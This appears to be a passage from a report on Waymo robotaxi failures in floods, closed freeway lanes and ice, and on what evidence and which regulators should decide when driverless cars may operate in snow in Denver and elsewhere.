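The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a second recall, number 26E086, covers eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That article and Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, both report that the recall applies to all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said none of the incidents caused a collision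 or injury, and it was still working on a remedy in November.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing two incidents. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and a day later a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May events.

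As with the floods, Waymo had tightened the conditions for driving and the failure recurred. A rule that keeps cars away from closed lanes works only if the company knows which lanes are closed, just as a flood rule works only if an alert arrives in time. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets. Like any geofence, this ban is much more reliable, but it also prevents all the freeway trips that would have had no problems.

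It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. The first recall lists 13 entries over 38 days, and the second lists 11 incidents over 40 days. Even if the cars had driven the same number of freeway miles in both periods and every event had been independent, the counts would be consistent with anything from a 60% fall in the underlying rate to a 90% rise. But seven of the events happened on one day, so they weren't independent, and the restrictions changed how much the cars drove. The two filings may also count events differently.

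Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies reports that an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car was right to stop but didn't stay stopped for long enough. The same weakness could matter in snow if a car slows for ice and then speeds up as soon as the road looks dark and wet again.

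### Ice in Atlanta

The closest case to snow in a warm city is the ice storm forecast for Atlanta on the weekend of 24 January 2026. The National Weather Service warned of up to an inch of ice, and officials asked everyone to stay off the roads after Saturday evening. As of that Friday, Waymo had not changed its service but said it would adjust operations to the conditions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, which still had a standby operator in each vehicle, said it would suspend service if necessary.

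These plans show that the companies had more than a day to decide, but not how either company's cars handle ice. By contrast, Waymo had no official warning of the Atlanta flood four months later. Winter weather can still arrive earlier than forecast or in a different place, but a large ice storm is among the easier hazards to avoid by keeping cars parked.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened another federal investigation, this one into whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving", detects and responds to poor visibility. It followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A human driver has to supervise the system, so the driver also failed to prevent each crash, and cases where a driver took over in time may be missing from the record. The investigation is relevant to how cameras cope with poor visibility, but it can't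 show how a driverless Tesla would respond.

### Which step failed

| Case | Did the car notice? | Did it respond correctly? | Where did it end up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Yes | No, it slowed and drove in | In a creek |
| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Unclear | No | Stuck in deep water |
| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Blocking flooded streets |
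| Power cut, December 2025 | Yes | Usually | Some cars blocked junctions |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | No | In construction zones |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Unclear | No | In construction zones |
| Officer's hand signal, May 2026 | Yes | Only at first | In a collision |

The Phoenix closures are the only case in the table that was definitely a failure to notice. Other such failures may have gone unreported because the car got through safely by luck, so this doesn't mean that detection is nearly solved. But the table does show that better detection alone would not have kept the San Antonio car out of the creek or cleared the junctions in San Francisco.

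### When stopping is dangerous

A car that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which works well if it can park nearby on dry ground. In the master's thesis *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Hanzhang Guo (2025) points out that even a car that has pulled over can disrupt traffic and make a rear-end crash more likely if it stays at the roadside for a long time.

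On ice, the danger to a stopped robotaxi comes from the vehicles behind it. At 30 mph with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a driver needs about 92 m to stop. If the robotaxi comes into view 60 m ahead, a driver who brakes immediately will still hit it at about 18 mph. Driving slowly to a side street may be safer than stopping at once, if the robotaxi still has enough grip to steer.

In a flood, a safe place can become unsafe while the car waits. The 2,200 kg car described earlier has its underside 15 cm above the road. If it stops in 15 cm of water that is rising by 2 cm a minute, it begins to float after about 14 minutes, quite possibly before anyone can retrieve it. It meets the definition of a minimal risk condition when it stops, but no longer does a quarter of an hour later. The software would have to account for how the water level will change, and preferably turn the car round before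 it reaches the water.

A stopped car can also endanger people nowhere near it. A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction may be at little risk of a crash, but it can delay an ambulance. The European Commission's definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't cover this harm. An ambulance driver can usually steer around one stopped car, but dozens can close a street. In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor. Koopman asked what would have happened in San Francisco if the emergency had been an earthquake.

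Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, while it waits for remote help, arguably has a level 3 system rather than a level 4 one. A level 3 system drives the car but relies on a person to take over when prompted. Smith's proposal would make it harder for a company to count any stop as safe. But a minimum alone wouldn't determine what a car should do on an icy road with no shoulder, where every option may fall short of it.

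The main alternative to stopping is to slow down and continue. Guo prefers this but warns that a car may slow too little or too much if its designers haven't measured how the conditions affect it. He treats a car as inside its ODD only while it can brake within the distance at which it detects obstacles. This would help on packed snow but not in San Antonio, because a car moving slowly enough to stop for deep water can still drive into it.

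### What the four answers can claim

Restricting where and when the cars drove was the quickest remedy. Waymo changed its limits on the day of the San Antonio flood, while the software fix was still unfinished a month later. Restrictions work best when the company can check them easily and in advance, as with a ban on freeways or a pause before a forecast storm. They failed in Atlanta because the weather arrived before the alerts. They also disrupt service heavily where the hazard is common. San Antonio's service opened in February and went through its longest pause so far within three months.

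San Antonio and the power cut show different limits of run-time monitors. In San Antonio, the car detected the danger, so a better novelty detector would have added little unless its alarm forced the car to stop. In the power cut, the cars registered uncertainty and requested help, but too many did so at once. Monitors are most likely to help in cases like Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs they hadn't recognised. Even there, an alarm for unfamiliar scenes might not have gone off, since a freeway ramp with an unrecognised sign looks much like any other ramp.

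Developers who rely on training can point to the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed. Few of its engineers had probably planned for a power cut on that scale, yet a general rule for dark lights worked most of the time. The record of repairs is less encouraging, since closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations in a new NHTSA inquiry happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times. Some of these updates may still have reduced the rate of failure, but the public counts don't show by how much.

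These events only partly support the belief that surprises never end. Any engineer would list floods, roadworks, police officers, school buses and dark traffic lights. Waymo was surprised by how its cars behaved in particular versions of them, such as a flood on a faster road or hundreds of dark junctions at once. Koopman's warnings about combinations, and about many cars needing help together, therefore hold up well. His heavy tail of rare conditions gets less support, because the same few problems kept recurring. In Good and Turing's terms, many repeats in a log suggest that a developer needs to get better at fixing problems it has already found.

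That conclusion has limits, because recalls and news reports favour repeated failures, which are the kind that persuade a company or a regulator to act. A single mistake that hurt nobody would probably not appear in either source, so the public record is likely to miss the one-off surprises that would be evidence for a heavy tail.

### Successes and near misses

To judge how well the cars handle floods, outsiders would need to know how often the cars respond correctly. Suppose Waymo's cars drove into four dangerously flooded roads in a year. The failure rate would be 0.2% if they had encountered 2,000 such roads and 50% if they had encountered only eight, but the headlines would look the same. Waymo could publish how many flooded roads its cars detected, how many they stopped for or turned away from, and how many they entered. Counting the ones the cars never detected would require checking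 recordings against flood reports afterward.

Waymo reported how many dark signals its cars crossed during the power cut, but not how many cars had to wait, how long they waited, or how often they blocked an emergency vehicle. Those figures would show whether more remote assistants would have been enough or whether the fleet should have left the streets much earlier. For the freeway repairs, the most useful figures would be how many closed lanes the cars passed and how many they entered, before and after each software update.

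A company could use weather records to help test its restrictions, by comparing when each road flooded with when the first official alert was issued and when its last car left the area. If alerts usually come an hour before the water, Atlanta was an exception, and clearing the streets faster might be enough. If alerts often come after the water, the company needs its own rain gauges, an earlier trigger for the restrictions, or a car that reliably stops short of deep water.

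## What evidence should lift a limit on driving in snow, and who judges it

Waymo ends a storm pause when the weather clears. On 1 December 2026, its app told riders in Los Angeles that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026). But a company can lift a standing limit on snow while snow is still falling, if its cars can handle it. Denver is the best place to see how a company decides this. The city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, or 47 by the airport's 30-year normal, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets under five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

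### What Waymo has told Denver about snow

In July 2025, David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" its system for fully driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver*. Validation means testing whether the system can do what engineers have trained it to do. That September, Waymo (2025) announced that it was coming to Denver with a system "engineered to autonomously sustain operations in harsher climates". Both statements can be true, because a company can design a system for harsh weather before tests have shown that it works there.

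Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the same month that falling snow was less of a problem than the way "the roads completely change", and that the system needed more experience of it (Westword, 2025). In November 2025, Waymo was still validating its newest system for snow and ice (Waymo, 2025).

Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. About a dozen Waymo cars spent it mapping the city with employees in the driver's seat, and the company did not open "early in 2026" as planned, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*. In July, Waymo announced that it would soon carry employees without a driver. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that by mid-August the cars often drove with no one inside. Waymo began carrying the public on 1 September, according to its announcement, *Welcoming our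 first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

Going from supervised driving to employee rides and then to public rides is a sensible way to limit risk. But the driverless steps were all in summer, so they provided no evidence about driving in snow. At the launch, Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. According to TNW, the company has said that the cars come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing in snow and winter conditions in late November.

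Denver's first measurable snow of the season fell on 3 December, the second-latest date on record, according to Denver7's *Denver weather*. Public reports don't establish whether Waymo's driverless cars kept running that day.

Either answer would have shown little, because the official snowfall was a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm) on a day with 0.83 inches of rain, according to CBS News' *Denver's first snow recorded, rain record set*. The gauge is also at the airport, on the plains outside Waymo's service area. Forecasters expected a colder storm that weekend, with 3 inches or more possible in the metro area, which would be a much better test.

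### Who accepts the evidence

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would have to approve a wider operational design domain (ODD) before Waymo could run driverless cars on roads with widespread snow or ice.

Once the state lost confidence, the DMV's freeway ban put the burden of proof on Waymo. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the restrictions would last until Waymo demonstrated "effective corrective actions" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo is now testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The same arrangement would suit snow, with the company collecting evidence with specialists at the wheel and the state judging it. But Groveman didn't specify a required number of miles or closed lanes, so outsiders can't tell in advance what would be enough.

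California also has a Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid rides. Waymo asked the commission to approve its new electric van, the Ojai, before adding it to the paid driverless fleet there. The Ojai already carries riders in Denver and has extra cleaning equipment for snow.

In practice, Colorado leaves Waymo to decide when its Denver cars may drive in snow. City officials explained the arrangement to a Denver City Council committee in November 2026, Denver7 reported. A state law, Senate Bill 17-213, bars cities from regulating automated driving. The state's Public Utilities Commission had no application form for driverless cars, so it classed Waymo's as "luxury limousines". Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official assessed the claim. Denver can't revoke the permit or require Waymo to share data.

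A reasonable argument for statewide rules is that a car shouldn't have to apply a different definition of snow after crossing a city boundary, and Waymo's service area extends slightly into neighbouring Lakewood. But a state with uniform rules can still require companies to publish their snow limits.

Denver's police are setting up a tool to record incidents that aren't crimes, such as when a Waymo drove into a farmers market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road. The tool could give the city a small, independent record of surprises, although it would mostly contain those that officers hear about. Police also responded to four Waymo crashes in the city. None injured anyone, and Waymo wasn't at fault in any.

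In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 makes the weather limits part of type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. According to TNW, the regulation's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) includes environmental restrictions. When a car reaches the boundary of its ODD, Annex II requires it to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition. These rules will matter to Waymo, which wants to open a service in Munich by late 2027. According to Germany's approval authority, the EU-wide limit for fully automated vehicles in small series is 1,500 a year, which also limits how many cars can make the same mistake.

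Type approval doesn't remove the technical difficulty, since the car still has to detect the snow and find a safe place to stop.

The United Nations rules of June 2026 call for monitoring after deployment, which could show that a snow limit was too loose. If the final rules kept the draft's requirement to state the operational design domain (ODD), the limit would at least be visible. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence justifies changing it.

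### Moving the limit early or waiting for outside proof

Developers have a good argument against keeping a limit too long, because when a robotaxi company parks its fleet, many of its customers will travel through the same snow with a human driver. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. If even half of that reduction held in Denver's snow, each unnecessary pause would probably cause more injuries.

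Some evidence can come only from driverless operation. For example, a supervised test can't fully show what happens when a car gets stuck in a snowbank with nobody inside. Waymo says its system passes a formal safety review before deployment and has published the criteria.

Critics object that pedestrians on an icy street never agreed to take part, and that the company judging the evidence profits if the limit is lifted. Several Denver council members were frustrated, and one said the state had rushed its law through and left the city unable to protect the public. A group representing rideshare drivers, who compete with Waymo for fares, wants strong regulation or a complete ban. Their financial interest doesn't make their request for outside oversight wrong.

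Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for autonomy at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Denver Gazette in 2025 that Waymo needed more testing. He asked how its sensors would read snow-covered signs and whether hail could damage the sensors on the roof. He also credited much of the company's success to its slow, careful approach.

The disagreement is easier to handle if the rules treat tightening and relaxing a limit differently. A company should be able to tighten a limit by itself within minutes, because it bears the loss of fares if it pauses too early. It should have to convince somebody else before relaxing one, because resuming too early endangers other people. Regulators would need enough expertise to judge such requests well, or slow approval could keep a safer car off the road for another winter.

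### Snow miles with a trained driver

Supervised driving in real snow is the most direct evidence, but it takes many miles to establish a convincing crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a company needs about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below that benchmark. Waymo had reported only tens of thousands of snowy miles by October 2025.

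A safe car could also fail this test. Suppose Waymo's cars were as safe in snow as they are in its current cities, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. They would have about a 41% chance of at least one injury crash in 800,000 miles. After one crash, the company would need a total of about 1.26 million miles, with no further crashes, to make the same claim. If people crash twice as often in snow as they do overall, the required distances halve, but someone first has to measure the human crash rate on the same roads in the same weather.

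Denver's fleet has 60 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day on 30 snowy days a winter, the fleet would need more than four winters to cover 800,000 miles. A fleet of 600 would need about 13 snowy days, which is practical for a large company. But if one snowy day in 20 brings freezing rain, there is about an even chance that none of those 13 days would include any. The company could then reach 800,000 miles without any evidence about one of the most dangerous winter conditions. Spreading the cars over several cities would help, because they would encounter more storms.

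The trained driver may also prevent crashes that the car would have had on its own. If drivers take over 40 times in 100,000 snowy miles, the company has to work out how many of those events would have ended in a crash, usually by replaying them in simulation. The count will be too low if the simulator assumes too much grip, so an outside reviewer would need to examine the takeovers as well as the crashes.

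### Stops on a closed course

On a test track, engineers can test dangerous situations without endangering the public. They can put a dummy 60 m ahead on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 and repeat the test at different speeds. Even if it brakes immediately, a car can stop in that distance only from about 24 mph or less. The test therefore shows whether the planner slows the car before there is anything to stop for, which the lidar benchmarks couldn't show.

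Sixty successful runs would give 95% confidence that the failure rate on that ice is below 5%. That's a weak claim for public roads, where a fleet may brake thousands of times in one storm. But one repeated failure would be enough to keep the limit in place.

Track tests provide little evidence about conditions that nobody thought to build. Engineers choose where the ice is, its temperature, its thickness and what stands on it. On Denver's streets, meltwater refreezes at night, so a car could meet ice under a clear sky after a storm. Engineers can copy that on a track once they think of it, but they can't use the track to estimate how many similar conditions they have missed.

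### Simulation checked against a real storm

Simulation can cover far more combinations than a track, if its predictions hold in real snow. To check them fairly, the company would lock its simulator's settings, and then an outsider would pick a recorded storm that the engineers haven't used. The simulator would predict how far away the car detects each object and how long it takes to stop, and the outsider would compare those predictions with the recording.

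The reviewer should ask for separate results for each surface, because errors on different surfaces can cancel out in an average. Suppose the storm contains 40 stops in slush and 10 on ice. The simulator predicts 38 m for each slush stop when the car needs 30 m, and 60 m for each ice stop when the car needs 92 m. Its average error is zero, even though it badly underestimates the stopping distance on ice, where a crash is most likely.

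If the simulator made good predictions for several unfamiliar storms, that would be a reason to trust it in similar storms. It could still leave out other winter conditions, such as refrozen meltwater or brine streaks.

### Release by severity

A company can also lift its limit in steps, such as the examples below. At each step, it would start with trained drivers, then carry employees and finally the public.

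| Step | Conditions | What is new for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flurries that melt on a road above 2 °C | Flakes in the lidar data |
| 2 | Less than 5 mm of snow on the road | Partly hidden lane lines, less grip |
| 3 | Packed snow and snowbanks | Narrower streets, much longer stops |
| 4 | Ice and freezing rain | Very little grip, with little visible warning |

Lifting the limit in steps, without a safety driver, produces evidence that supervised driving can't, because nobody is there to take over. It also limits the harm from early mistakes, especially if the company begins with a few cars on slow streets. But success at one step is weak evidence about the next, because some conditions change abruptly. Snow covers lane lines gradually, but a wet road can turn to ice when the temperature drops a degree or two. At 30 mph, a stop that takes 46 m on packed snow takes 92 m on ice.

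A trip that starts in flurries can end on packed snow, so before a company opens any step to driverless cars, it should have to show that they can get off the road safely in the conditions of the next step. For step 1, that means finding a parking place with 5 mm of snow on the ground, even though the cars aren't yet allowed to carry passengers in it. This rule would also make a European minimum risk manoeuvre more credible, since the company would have tested it in conditions beyond the car's limit.

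Denver could learn much of this from a short public record of the snow level at which Waymo withdraws its driverless cars, when it last withdrew them, and how many were still on the street when snow passed that level. The city can't require that record. Officials told the council committee that they expect changes to state law as early as 2027, and that Denver will begin working with the state when the legislative session opens in January.
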